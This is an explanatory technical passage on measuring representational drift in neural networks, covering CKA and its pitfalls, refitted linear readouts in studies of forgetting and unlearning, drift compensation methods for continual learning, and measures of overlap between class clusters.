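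The distance matrix is unaffected by spread, rotations, reflections and shared shifts. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, is also unaffected by the overall scale of the distances because it compares only their rank order. If every distance halved, the match would still be perfect.

Sampling error remains even when the same inputs are run through both checkpoints, because each distance is between centroids computed from different inputs. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 inputs per cluster, the error adds 81.92 on average to a squared distance, so centroids that are truly 10 apart appear to be about √181.92 ≈ 13.5 apart. If the variance doubles and the true centroids don't move, the apparent distance grows to about 16.2. Subtracting the expected squared error, as before, corrects for this if the researcher estimates that error separately at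 each checkpoint.

Distances can also change substantially with no loss of information. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that respond to a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are spaced a quarter turn apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Subtracting the activations of two opposite units gives the input's coordinate along their shared axis, so for any rotation of the four preferred directions together, a linear readout can recover the input exactly.

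But the distances between activations depend on that starting angle. If the preferred directions line up with four test inputs spaced 90° apart, each input activates one unit, and neighbouring inputs are √2 apart in activation space. If all the preferred directions turn by 45°, each input activates two units, and neighbours are only 1 apart. Rotating the activations cannot produce this change, because rotations preserve distances. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can make such codes drift, and that the effect appears in networks trained on images.

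Similarity matrices also give incomplete information about performance. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) reviews theories of very wide networks in which the similarities between activations help determine how the outputs change. But predicting performance over the course of learning with these theories also requires the similarities between the gradients that drive training, as well as information about the outputs.

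### Centered kernel alignment

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks, including networks with layers of different widths. With *X* and *Y* centred as before, *XX*ᵀ is a table of dot products that records how similar each pair of inputs is at the baseline, and *YY*ᵀ is the same table at the later checkpoint. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It simplifies to

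CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

and runs from 0 to 1. Two of the forgetting studies discussed below print this formula with the norms in the denominator squared, which must be a misprint, because a layer compared with itself would then generally not score 1.

In the example, CKA is 1 after the rotation. The contraction reduces the horizontal variance from 4 + 1 = 5 to 1 + 1 = 2, where the first term in each sum comes from the gap between the clusters and the second from the spread within them. The covariance between old and new horizontal positions is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and the vertical variance stays at 1. CKA is therefore (3² + 1²) / (√(5² + 1²) × √(2² + 1²)) ≈ 0.88. Rotations, reflections, shared shifts and uniform scaling don't change CKA, so it is also 0.88 if the clusters double in width around fixed centroids, which is equivalent to the contraction scaled up by two.

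A high score means the inputs are arranged similarly in the two layers, but *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that it does not establish that one layer is a copy of the other. After the rotation, the score is perfect even though the old readout performs at chance.

Low scores can mislead too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the points move together a very long way in one direction. If the moving points are a share ρ of the data and their mean was originally at μ, measured from the overall mean, CKA approaches a limit that can be written as

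[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × ‖μ‖² / ‖Σ‖,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the data before the move. Suppose that cluster A moves straight up, parallel to the old boundary. The old readout still gets 97.7%, but CKA falls towards 1 × 4 / √26 ≈ 0.78. With smaller groups the limit can be far lower. For one outlier among 10,000 points, ρ / (1 − ρ) is about 0.0001, so CKA will usually approach zero even though all the other points stayed where they were.

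Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to almost 0, while a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and the altered activations. Moving the activations of just one image also produced a low CKA, but they had to be moved much further.

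Davari and colleagues then trained the network to change its CKA scores while imitating its original outputs. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version with high similarity between all layers and 85.4% for one with low similarity. Another version, whose grid of scores between layers looked like a Christmas tree, was 85.5% accurate. In the high-similarity version, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, as in their theory, although the training objective did not specify this. They made these changes deliberately and accept that many applications will not encounter them, but they also cite work on large networks in which a few dominant images made the later layers look highly similar.

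CKA can also fail in the opposite way, by staying high when information is lost, which is probably more worrying for anyone monitoring for such loss. Davari and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues, who removed low-variance directions from activations and found that readout accuracy fell significantly while CKA barely changed. The same thing happens in the example if we add a third unit with a variance of 1,000 that is unrelated to the clusters. If A and B then merge completely, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 50%, but CKA stays above 0.9999 because nearly all of the similarity between inputs comes from the third unit.

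Small samples also inflate CKA. Suppose that *X* and *Y* contain only independent random noise, with *n* inputs and *p* dimensions. Each of the *p*² entries of *Y*ᵀ*X* is a sum of *n* random products with an expected square of *n*, so the numerator is about *np*². In *X*ᵀ*X*, the *p* diagonal entries are each about *n*, and the roughly *p*² other entries have an expected square of *n*. The denominator is therefore about *n*²*p* + *np*², and CKA is about *p* / (*n* + *p*). With 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated layers would score 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.29 on 10,000 inputs.

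Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller. Researchers can measure the bias by shuffling the rows of *Y*, which pairs each input with a random other one, and recalculating CKA. In tests on pairs of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a nonlinear version that depends mostly on close neighbours needed 30,000.

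Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and suggest adding Procrustes. For drift, a table of each cluster's displacement also helps show whether a low CKA comes from the whole layer or from one class.

### The angle and threshold of a boundary

A linear readout computes *w* · *h* + *b* and chooses one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The vector *w* sets the direction of the boundary, which lies at right angles to it, and *b* sets the position. If a readout refitted at the later checkpoint has weights *w*′ and *b*′, the angle θ between the two boundaries satisfies

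cos θ = (*w* · *w*′) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*w*′‖).

The threshold *t* = −*b* / ‖*w*‖ is the boundary's position along *w*, and the shift is *t*′ − *t*. In the two-cluster example, the rotation turns the boundary by 90° and leaves the threshold at 0, while the contraction changes neither. When the cats and dogs move to the right, the angle is 0° and the threshold moves from 3 to 6. The shift means little when the angle is large, because the two thresholds are measured along different directions.

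A boundary can also turn without any centroid moving. For two normally distributed clusters with the same covariance *C*, the best *w* is proportional to *C*⁻¹(*m*_A − *m*_B). If A and B keep their original centroids and variances of 1, but the two units become correlated within each cluster, with a correlation of 0.8, the best boundary turns by 39°. The old readout would still be 97.7% accurate, so an alarm based on the angle would go off even though its accuracy had not fallen. A refitted readout would be more than 99.9% accurate, because it could use the correlation to cancel some of the noise.

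Sampling error has a large effect on angles in high dimensions. If a researcher computes *m*_A − *m*_B in the earlier 4,096-dimensional layer, with centroids 10 apart, from 100 inputs per cluster and then repeats this with 100 new inputs per cluster, the expected cosine similarity between the two differences is about 100 / 181.92 ≈ 0.55, an angle of 57°. This happens even though the model hasn't changed and both directions separate the clusters almost perfectly. So it makes sense to use the same inputs for both fits and to check whether a large angle affects accuracy.

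### Testing an old readout against a refitted one

Accuracy can be tested directly. The researcher divides the reference inputs in two, fits a readout to the first half at the baseline, and measures its accuracy on the second half, *a*₀. At the later checkpoint, the old readout is applied to the new activations of the second half, which gives *a*_old. The researcher then fits a new readout to the new activations of the first half, with the same settings, and tests it on the second half to get *a*_new. The old readout's loss splits into two parts:

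*a*₀ − *a*_old = (*a*₀ − *a*_new) + (*a*_new − *a*_old).

The first bracket is the loss that refitting cannot repair, and the second is the loss from a misplaced boundary. The rotation's loss of 47.7 percentage points comes entirely from the second bracket, and the contraction's loss of 13.6 points comes entirely from the first.

| Measure | Rotation | Contraction | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|
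| Raw displacement | 2.83 | 1 | changes in spread |
| Displacement divided by baseline spread | 2.83 | 1 | choice of units; later changes in spread |
| Cosine change of a centroid | 1 | 0 | changes in the centroid's length |
| Displacement after Procrustes alignment | 0 | 1 | rotations, reflections, shared shifts |
| Relative change in distance between centroids | 0 | 0.5 | rotations, reflections, shared shifts, changes in spread |
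| Linear CKA (1 means no change) | 1 | 0.88 | rotations, reflections, shared shifts, uniform scaling |
| Angle between old and refitted boundaries | 90° | 0° | changes in gap or spread that leave the best boundary in place |
| Shift of the threshold | 0 | 0 | the same, and rotations about the origin |
| Accuracy of the old readout | 50% | 84.1% | movement parallel to the old boundary |
| Accuracy of a refitted readout | 97.7% | 84.1% | any invertible linear change |

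If the old readout fails and the refitted one does well, the information has moved. If both fail, the information is probably no longer linearly available at that layer, but it may still exist in another form or could survive in a different layer. For example, if cluster A spread into a ring around cluster B, a circle would separate them but no straight line would.

A refitted readout should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out inputs, because with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred inputs, a linear readout can fit almost any set of labels perfectly. Related inputs, such as the answers to one question in Sadeghi and Becker's dataset, must also stay on the same side of the split. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) fits readouts to robot-control models to predict the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it is handling, and keeps all the frames of an episode on the same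 side. Because positions are continuous, it replaces accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. *R*² can be very negative when a readout extrapolates badly, so the study reports any value below −1 as −1.

### What refitted readouts show about forgetting

Much of the evidence on this test comes from studies of catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. CKA between the activations before and after the second task stayed high in the early layers and fell sharply in the later ones. Resetting the later layers to their old weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the early layers restored far less. These results suggested that forgetting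 happens mainly in the later layers.

An appendix to the same paper suggests that much of the information needed for the first task remained in the network after forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues fitted a new linear model to the activations after forgetting. In a ResNet, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the new linear model raised it to 75.9%. In a DenseNet, accuracy had fallen from 86.9% to 47.5%, and the linear model raised it to 80.2%. As a control, they fitted the same kind of model to untrained networks, where it reached 42.0% and 44.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. The large number of activations available to the linear model therefore can't explain most of the recovery.

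But this model could use activations from several stages of the network. After forgetting, it relied more on the earlier stages, which had changed less. The result shows that the information survived somewhere in the network, but is weaker evidence about whether it survived in the last hidden layer.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) filled this gap by repeating the experiment with a separate readout for each block of layers. Before a ResNet was trained on the second task, a readout of its final block scored 85.8% on the first task. After that training, the network's own accuracy on the first task was 63.6%, while a refitted readout of the final block scored 80.1%. Of the total loss of about 22 points, fewer than 6 remained after refitting. The rest came from an output layer that no longer matched the activations.

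The study also compared these losses with the CKA scores from Ramasesh and colleagues. In the second-to-last block of the ResNet, CKA was only 0.31, but refitted accuracy had fallen by just 1.1 points. One block of a VGG network had a much higher CKA, 0.66, but its refitted accuracy had fallen by 6.1 points. In the two earliest ResNet blocks, where CKA was 0.97 and 0.93, the readouts improved slightly. CKA cannot distinguish an improvement from a loss because both are departures from the baseline. The comparison is slightly inexact because the CKA scores come from the earlier study's networks, not the ones the readouts were fitted to.

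The loss was larger with longer task sequences. The study split CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, into ten tasks and trained a ResNet on each in turn. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, and refitting the readout raised it to 64.8%. This suggests that the misplaced output layer accounted for about 44 points of the loss, with about 17 points remaining after refitting.

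Refitting also changed the comparison between networks. Making the ResNet four times as wide raised its own final accuracy on the first task only from 20.8% to 21.2%, but raised its refitted accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that width made little difference to forgetting, which they measured by the network's own accuracy. Storing 20 images from each old class and replaying them during training beat plain fine-tuning by 40 points on the network's own accuracy, but by only 11 points after refitting. In all of these experiments, the network was told which task each image belonged to. The study left the harder case, where the network has to choose among the classes of all tasks, for later work.

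In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about smaller pieces of information. They kept the old readouts and transformed the new activations. To do this, they fitted a linear map that took each image's new activation as close as possible to its old one, then tested the map on other images. Unlike refitting a readout, this uses no class labels. In the two-cluster example, such a map would undo the rotation and restore the old readout to 97.7%. It could not repair the contraction, because stretching the clusters apart again would increase their spread by the same factor.

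Filus and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the old activations of each task and used its features to represent individual visual patterns. After the network trained on further tasks, many features that had been active for the old images became inactive, and the linear map reactivated a large share of them. On a pair of tasks with 20 classes each, almost none stayed inactive after mapping when the network had trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that penalises changes to the network's old outputs. The map generally restored fewer features as the number of later tasks grew. A simple nonlinear map did no better than the linear one, so there is no sign that the linear map missed features because it was linear.

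However, their categories make permanent loss look rare. They call a feature "lost" only if the map fails to restore it and a classifier trained to predict it from the new activations has an F1 score of exactly zero. A single correct detection raises the F1 score above zero, so a feature can count as "decodable" when hardly anything remains of it. The accuracy of these classifiers is more informative than the number of features in each category.

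The test can also be used to check unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model, where a successful readout is a sign of failure. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applied seven unlearning methods to image classifiers. Several of them reduced the network's own accuracy on the unwanted class to 0%, yet a refitted readout could often still identify the class. But a refitted readout also identified 45.1% of these images in a model retrained without the class, presumably because features learned for other classes helped. Accuracy well above 45% is therefore a better sign of leftover knowledge than accuracy above zero. After one method, UNSIR, the readout's accuracy was 54.2% on the unwanted class but only 23.9% on the classes the model was supposed to keep, so UNSIR had damaged the representation as a whole instead of removing one class.

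## Estimating how old clusters moved when their data are gone

Every measure described so far requires the old inputs, which sometimes no longer exist. A hospital may have to delete its patients' scans after training a classifier on them, yet still want the classifier to learn new diseases. It then can't run the old scans through the updated classifier to see where the old clusters moved. Researchers in continual learning have developed several ways to estimate this movement from the new data alone.

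### Classifying with stored centroids

In this setting, a network learns its classes in stages, perhaps ten classes at a time, and trains only on the current stage's images. After each stage, researchers calculate the centroid of each new class, store it and discard the images. The classifier assigns an image *x* to the class *c* with the smallest distance ‖*f*ₜ(*x*) − *m*_c‖, where *f*ₜ(*x*) is the image's activation after stage *t* and *m*_c is the stored centroid of class *c*.

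The rule is convenient because adding a class requires only a new centroid, with no change to the network's output layer. But the activation comes from the current network, while the centroid may come from a much older one. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) notes that this mismatch biases predictions towards the newest classes, whose centroids are the most up to date.

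*Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* traced much of the forgetting to outdated centroids by recalculating them from the old images. A real application wouldn't have those images, but in experiments any estimate can be compared with the recalculated, or true, centroids.

### Semantic Drift Compensation

The method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, Semantic Drift Compensation, assumes that an old cluster moved in much the same way as the current images that were close to it. It has four steps:

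1. Before training on the new stage, run the current images through the network and record each activation *z*ᵢ.
2. After training, run them again to get *z*′ᵢ. The drift vector of image *i* is δᵢ = *z*′ᵢ − *z*ᵢ.
3. For each stored centroid *m*, give image *i* the weight *w*ᵢ = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *m*‖² / 2σ²), where σ is the kernel width.
4. Add the weighted mean of the drift vectors to the centroid: *m*′ = *m* + Σ*w*ᵢδᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

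Suppose σ is 1 and two current images lie at distances 1 and 2 from a centroid stored at (3, 1). The nearer image drifts by (1, 0) and the farther by (0, 1). Their weights are e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 and e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, which add up to 0.742. The estimated drift is (0.607, 0.135) / 0.742 ≈ (0.82, 0.18), so the corrected centroid is (3.82, 1.18).

The result depends on the width σ. With σ = 0.3, the nearer image would get nearly all the weight and the estimate would be (1, 0). With σ = 10, the two images would count almost equally and the estimate would be about (0.50, 0.50). Yu and colleagues normalised the activations and used σ = 0.3 for most datasets and 0.2 for CIFAR-100.

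They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200) and 100 kinds of flower, each in six stages, starting from a pre-trained network. With plain fine-tuning, correcting the centroids raised the final accuracy from 37.4% to 49.3% on birds and from 29.1% to 35.3% on flowers, but freezing the network after the first stage, which prevents drift, gave 50.3% and 76.9%. To beat freezing on both datasets, they had to combine the correction with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes. Together, the two methods reached 56.4% and 83.9%, with the centroid correction contributing only 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points.

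### Learning a map from old activations to new ones

Averaging nearby drift vectors works well if everything around a centroid shifts together, but it fails if the space rotates. For example, if training rotates a two-dimensional layer's space a quarter turn anticlockwise, a cluster at (2, 0) moves to (0, 2). Two current images at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (−1, 1) and (1, 1), so their drift vectors are (−2, 0) and (0, 2). Both images were equally far from the old centroid, so the estimated drift is the unweighted average, (−1, 1). This puts the centroid at (1, 1) instead of (0, 2).

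A linear map fitted to the same two images gives the right answer. Since (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the map sends it to the sum of their new positions, which is (0, 2).

Rypeść, Marczak and colleagues (2023), in *Category Adaptation Meets Projected Distillation in Generalized Continual Category Discovery*, used a learned map in a method called CAMP. They trained a small network ψ to minimise

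Σ‖ψ(*f*ₜ₋₁(*x*ᵢ)) − *f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ)‖²

over the current images, then replaced each stored centroid *m* with ψ(*m*). Fitting ψ requires no labels. This suited their experiments, in which many images had no labels and some classes had none at all.

CAMP also changes how the main network trains. Feature distillation, a common way to limit forgetting, penalises any difference between an image's new and old activations. CAMP instead uses another small network to estimate the old activation from the new one, and penalises only the error in that estimate. The clusters can therefore move further, as long as the small network can undo the movement.

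The true centroids ended up further from their stored positions than under ordinary feature distillation, but the corrected centroids were more accurate. For this purpose, predictable drift is better than small drift. On CIFAR-100 in five stages, the new penalty alone improved accuracy by 4.7 points, and adding a linear map for the centroids increased the gain to 20.2 points. On CUB-200, after the last stage, the map cut the distance to the true centroids by 44.8% for classes with some labels and by 28.8% for classes with none.

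*Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* provides the cleanest comparison between averaging and mapping because it applied both corrections to networks trained in the same way. Its method, Learnable Drift Compensation, usually fits a single linear layer after each stage. After ten stages of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 40.5% with stale centroids, 40.6% with Semantic Drift Compensation and 45.4% with the linear map. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the corresponding accuracies were 44.0%, 42.6% and 51.4%. For a pre-trained vision transformer on 196 types of car, accuracy was 53.4% with stale centroids, 53.3% with Semantic Drift Compensation and 62.9% with a learned map, here a two-layer network instead of a linear layer.

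Averaging drift vectors thus barely helped in any of the three cases. The study attributes this to larger drift when a network starts with a small first stage, but that can't explain the result for the pre-trained transformer. On CIFAR-100, the linear map was about as accurate as keeping 20 images of each old class and recalculating the centroids from them.

### Moving current images towards an old class

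Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, also averaged drift vectors, but used altered images. Their method, Adversarial Drift Compensation, takes the 100 current images closest to an old centroid and changes their pixels in three steps. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the image's activations and the centroid in the old network. The method then keeps the images that the old network assigns to the old class and averages their drift vectors.

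The altered images only have to move with the old class, even if they don't look like it to a person. Goswami and colleagues found that images close to the old centroid in the old network tended to be close to the true centroid in the new one. They attribute this to distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, an average of 59% of the images passed the check, and the procedure added 3.1% to the computation needed for training.

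They measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true drift on CIFAR-100 in five stages, using the same trained networks for both methods. For Semantic Drift Compensation, it averaged about 0.15 after the second stage and was negative for some classes, so the correction moved their centroids roughly the wrong way. For the altered images, it started around 0.9. However, cosine similarity ignores length, so an estimate with the right direction but half the distance would still score 1.

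The method matched the linear map at 45.4% over ten stages of CIFAR-100, but reached 47.6% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 51.4% for the linear map. The two studies report nearly identical results for stale centroids on these datasets, so this comparison across papers is more reliable than most.

### Updating the spread as well

A class's spread can change too, and a classifier that uses the spread then needs a new covariance matrix. *Task-recency bias strikes back* (Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues, 2024) describes AdaGauss, a method that represents each class as a normal distribution by storing its centroid and covariance matrix. After each stage, AdaGauss draws 10,000 random points from the old distribution, passes them through a learned map and calculates a new centroid and covariance from the results.

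Drawing points also avoids an error that nonlinear maps cause. Suppose a class has one-dimensional activations at −1 and 1, and training squares every activation. Both activations become 1, so the true centroid moves from 0 to 1. But squaring the stored centroid gives 0, even though the map is correct. If the method instead draws points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their squares average 1, which matches the true centroid.

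Using stored covariances also biases predictions towards new classes. In early stages, the activations of a class vary in relatively few directions, and their variance in the others is close to zero. The Mahalanobis distance divides by this variance, so it exaggerates the distance to old classes. AdaGauss adds a term to the training objective that keeps some variance in every direction. On the ImageNet subset, this reduced the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest from about 120,000 to 84.

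On CIFAR-100 split into ten stages, AdaGauss reached 46.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 42.9% without the covariance updates and to 24.6% without the centroid updates, so correcting the centroids mattered far more. EFC, an earlier method, corrects the centroids using a weighted average of drift vectors and leaves the covariances unchanged. On the ImageNet subset, AdaGauss's centroids were about 29% closer to their true positions than EFC's, and its covariances were about 39% closer to their true values.

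### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods increasingly address drift during training instead of only correcting it afterwards. *EKPC* (2025) combines a trainable drift correction with a penalty on changes to important parameters. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) limits drift by training on artificial substitutes for old data.

Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, train two maps alongside the network, one from old activations to new and one back. Their method, BiCyc, fits each map to pairs of old and new activations, and penalises the maps when a round trip doesn't return an activation to its starting point. The round-trip penalty alone would not be enough, because a map that doubles every distance and another that halves it also cancel out. On CIFAR-100 learned in ten stages, the two-way fitting raised accuracy from 46.8%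 to 49.4%, and adding the round-trip penalty raised it to 50.6%.

The table shows Xu and Krawczyk's comparison of final accuracy, in per cent, for networks trained from scratch in 10 or 20 stages. FeTrIL freezes the network after the first stage, so its old clusters don't drift. DPCR, from 2025, estimates the shift between stages, then uses stored class statistics to recalculate the classifier by ridge regression.

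| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 | CIFAR-100, 20 | TinyImageNet, 10 | TinyImageNet, 20 | ImageNet-100, 10 | ImageNet-100, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTrIL (frozen network) | 34.9 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 26.6 |
| Semantic Drift Compensation | 40.6 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 26.3 | 35.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial Drift Compensation | 46.5 | 35.1 | 32.3 | 18.1 | 38.3 | 25.1 |
| Learnable Drift Compensation | 45.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
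| AdaGauss | 46.8 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 27.5 | 51.1 | 42.6 |
| DPCR | 50.2 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 49.9 | 37.3 |
| BiCyc | 50.6 | 41.5 | 35.4 | 30.2 | 52.7 | 43.8 |

BiCyc has the highest figure in every column, but its lead over DPCR on CIFAR-100 in ten stages is smaller than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet in 20 stages, three of the six drift-correcting methods did worse than freezing the network, so the harm from a bad enough drift estimate can evidently outweigh the benefit of the extra learning.

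Differences of a few points between methods deserve little weight, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers run it. Xu and Krawczyk got 41.7% when they ran the public code for Learnable Drift Compensation on ImageNet-100, while the original study reported 51.4%. On CUB-200 in ten stages, Goswami and colleagues got 58.0% with Adversarial Drift Compensation and 41.6% with Semantic Drift Compensation, while Xu and Krawczyk got 49.5% and 50.3%. Xu and Krawczyk also corrected the TinyImageNet result for AdaGauss from 36.5% to 32.9%, because its public code had drawn the stages from only the first 100 of the 200 classes.

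Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean better centroids. AdaGauss and BiCyc change how the network trains, which can raise accuracy by improving the clusters themselves. Xu and Krawczyk measured the distance from each estimated centroid to the true one, and it was smaller for BiCyc than for AdaGauss or Learnable Drift Compensation. But they measured it in three separately trained networks, whose activations may have different scales. Dividing by each cluster's spread would have made the comparison fairer.

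### When the estimates fail

The most basic failure occurs when no current image is close to the old class. The estimate from Semantic Drift Compensation doesn't show this, because the method divides by the sum of the weights. If the two images in the first example were at distances 11 and 12 instead of 1 and 2, the estimate would be (1.00, 0.00), based almost entirely on one image 11 kernel widths away. The sum of the weights would drop from 0.742 to about 5 × 10⁻²⁷, so it would make sense to record the sum and distrust a correction when the sum is tiny.

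A learned map has a similar problem. If all the current activations lie along one line through the origin, a linear map can fit them perfectly and still move a centroid that is not on that line to any position. Altering the images helps to fill such gaps, but Goswami and colleagues warn that their method needs a fairly large amount of current data and a clear boundary between stages.

Even current images near an old cluster may be poor predictors of how it moved. Training pushes the current classes apart, while the old classes move mostly as a side effect, so the two can move differently from the same starting point. Testing the map on held-out current images would not reveal this, because they belong to the classes that training pushes apart. Keeping even a few images of some old classes, if the rules allow it, would provide a more direct test.

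Drift can also vary within a class. If one part of a cluster moves left and another moves up, the centroid moves by the average of the two movements, weighted by the number of images in each part. The current images near the old centroid may not have the same mix. Drawing points from a normal distribution helps only if the class is roughly normal. In the earlier example, if training raised activations to the fourth power instead of squaring them, the true centroid would still be 1, but the estimate from random points would be 3.

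It is unclear how complicated the maps need to be. In BiCyc, replacing the two-layer networks with linear maps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 to 4.2 points. Xu and Krawczyk interpret this as evidence that different parts of the space drift differently, but the two-layer networks had about 64 times as many parameters, and they acknowledge that they didn't test a linear version of equal size. In Learnable Drift Compensation, a linear map did slightly better than a two-layer network (45.4% against 43.7%), though the difference was within the variation between runs.

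Errors also build up, because each correction starts from the previous estimate. After ten stages, the centroids of the first classes have gone through nine corrections. If each correction adds an independent error of typical length 1, the total error is about √9 = 3, but if the errors all point the same way, it is 9. In Goswami and colleagues' test, the average cosine similarity between estimated and true drift fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 over the stages, so later corrections were themselves less accurate, in addition to starting from worse estimates.

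The drop in accuracy from 10 stages to 20 is weaker evidence of accumulation, because the frozen network's accuracy also fell, from 34.9% to 23.3% on CIFAR-100, even though it had no drift to correct. With more stages, the first one contains fewer classes, so the network learns less before it is frozen.

Finally, even accurate centroids cannot stop a classifier from confusing classes whose clusters overlap. Rypeść and colleagues point out that AdaGauss trains the network to distinguish only the current classes from one another, so old classes can begin to overlap with each other or with new ones.

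## Detecting overlap between concepts

The word "overlap" covers three situations, and each needs its own measures. Two clusters may occupy the same region of activation space, two concept directions may be non-orthogonal, or two features may fire on the same inputs. A feature fires when its activation is above some threshold, usually zero. Each kind of overlap can occur without the others, so evidence of one does not establish another.

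### Each kind of overlap on its own

Suppose a layer has two units, its activations for photographs without animals cluster around the origin, and every cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

If photographs of cats land around (1, 0) and photographs of dogs around (0, 1), the two concept directions are orthogonal. If no photograph shows both animals, the cat and dog features also never fire together. But the regions the photographs occupy still overlap. Their centroids are only 1.41 apart, and the best boundary between them mislabels 24% of the photographs.

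Suppose both clusters lie 20 units from the origin, in directions about 26° apart. The cosine similarity of the directions is 0.9, so they are far from orthogonal. Yet the centroids are 8.9 units apart, and about four points in a million fall on the wrong side of the best boundary.

Suppose photographs with only a cat lie at (10, 0), those with only a dog at (0, 10), and those with both animals at (10, 10). If half of the photographs with a cat also show a dog, the cat and dog features often fire together, even though their directions are orthogonal and the three groups are at least 10 apart. The photographs with both animals have to be a separate group, because if they belonged to both the cat cluster and the dog cluster, the clusters would share points and therefore overlap by definition.

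### Clusters in the same region

The Mahalanobis distance, which gave a scale for a centroid's movement, also gives one for the gap between two clusters. If clusters A and B have the same covariance matrix *C*, their separation is

*D* = √[(*m*_A − *m*_B)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*m*_A − *m*_B)].

*D* is the distance between the centroids in units of the clusters' spread. For two normally distributed clusters of equal size, the best boundary lies halfway between the centroids, *D*/2 standard deviations from each. A point falls on the wrong side with probability Φ(−*D*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. In the earlier contraction example, *D* fell from 4 to 2 as the clusters moved closer together, which raised the error rate from 2.3% to 15.9%.

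The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two probability densities *p* and *q* coincide. It is the integral of √(*pq*), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no region. For normal clusters with equal covariance, only the line through the centroids matters, so the densities can be written with means *D*/2 and −*D*/2 and a variance of 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives

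√(*pq*) = exp(−*D*²/8) × exp(−*x*²/2)/√(2π).

The last factor is a standard normal density, which integrates to 1, so the coefficient is exp(−*D*²/8). It is 0.135 for *D* = 4 and 0.607 for *D* = 2.

When the clusters have different spreads, the coefficient can reveal a distinction that *D* misses. Suppose two clusters share a centroid, and each of ten independent units has a standard deviation of 1 in one cluster and 3 in the other. The separation *D* is zero and a linear readout can do little better than chance, but the coefficient is only 0.078. The best possible boundary, which curves around the narrower cluster, has an error rate of at most half the coefficient, or less than 4%.

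The silhouette score, used earlier to judge t-SNE plots, is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*) for each point, where *a* is the point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The within-to-between scatter ratio compares two covariance matrices, which Papyan and colleagues write as Σ_W and Σ_B. Σ_W is the average covariance of activations around their own class's centroid, and Σ_B is the covariance of the centroids around the overall mean. For classes of equal size, the two matrices add up to the covariance of all the data. The simplest ratio is trace(Σ_W)/trace(Σ_B), which rises as clusters spread out or their centroids move closer together. A variant counts the spread only along the directions in which the centroids differ.

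The table shows these measures for the two-unit example and for a layer with 4,094 extra units that have a variance of 1 but no information about the class.

| Measure | *D* = 4, 2 units | *D* = 2, 2 units | *D* = 4, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the best boundary | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| Silhouette score, from average distances | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
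| Within-to-between scatter ratio | 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Ratio along the line between centroids | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

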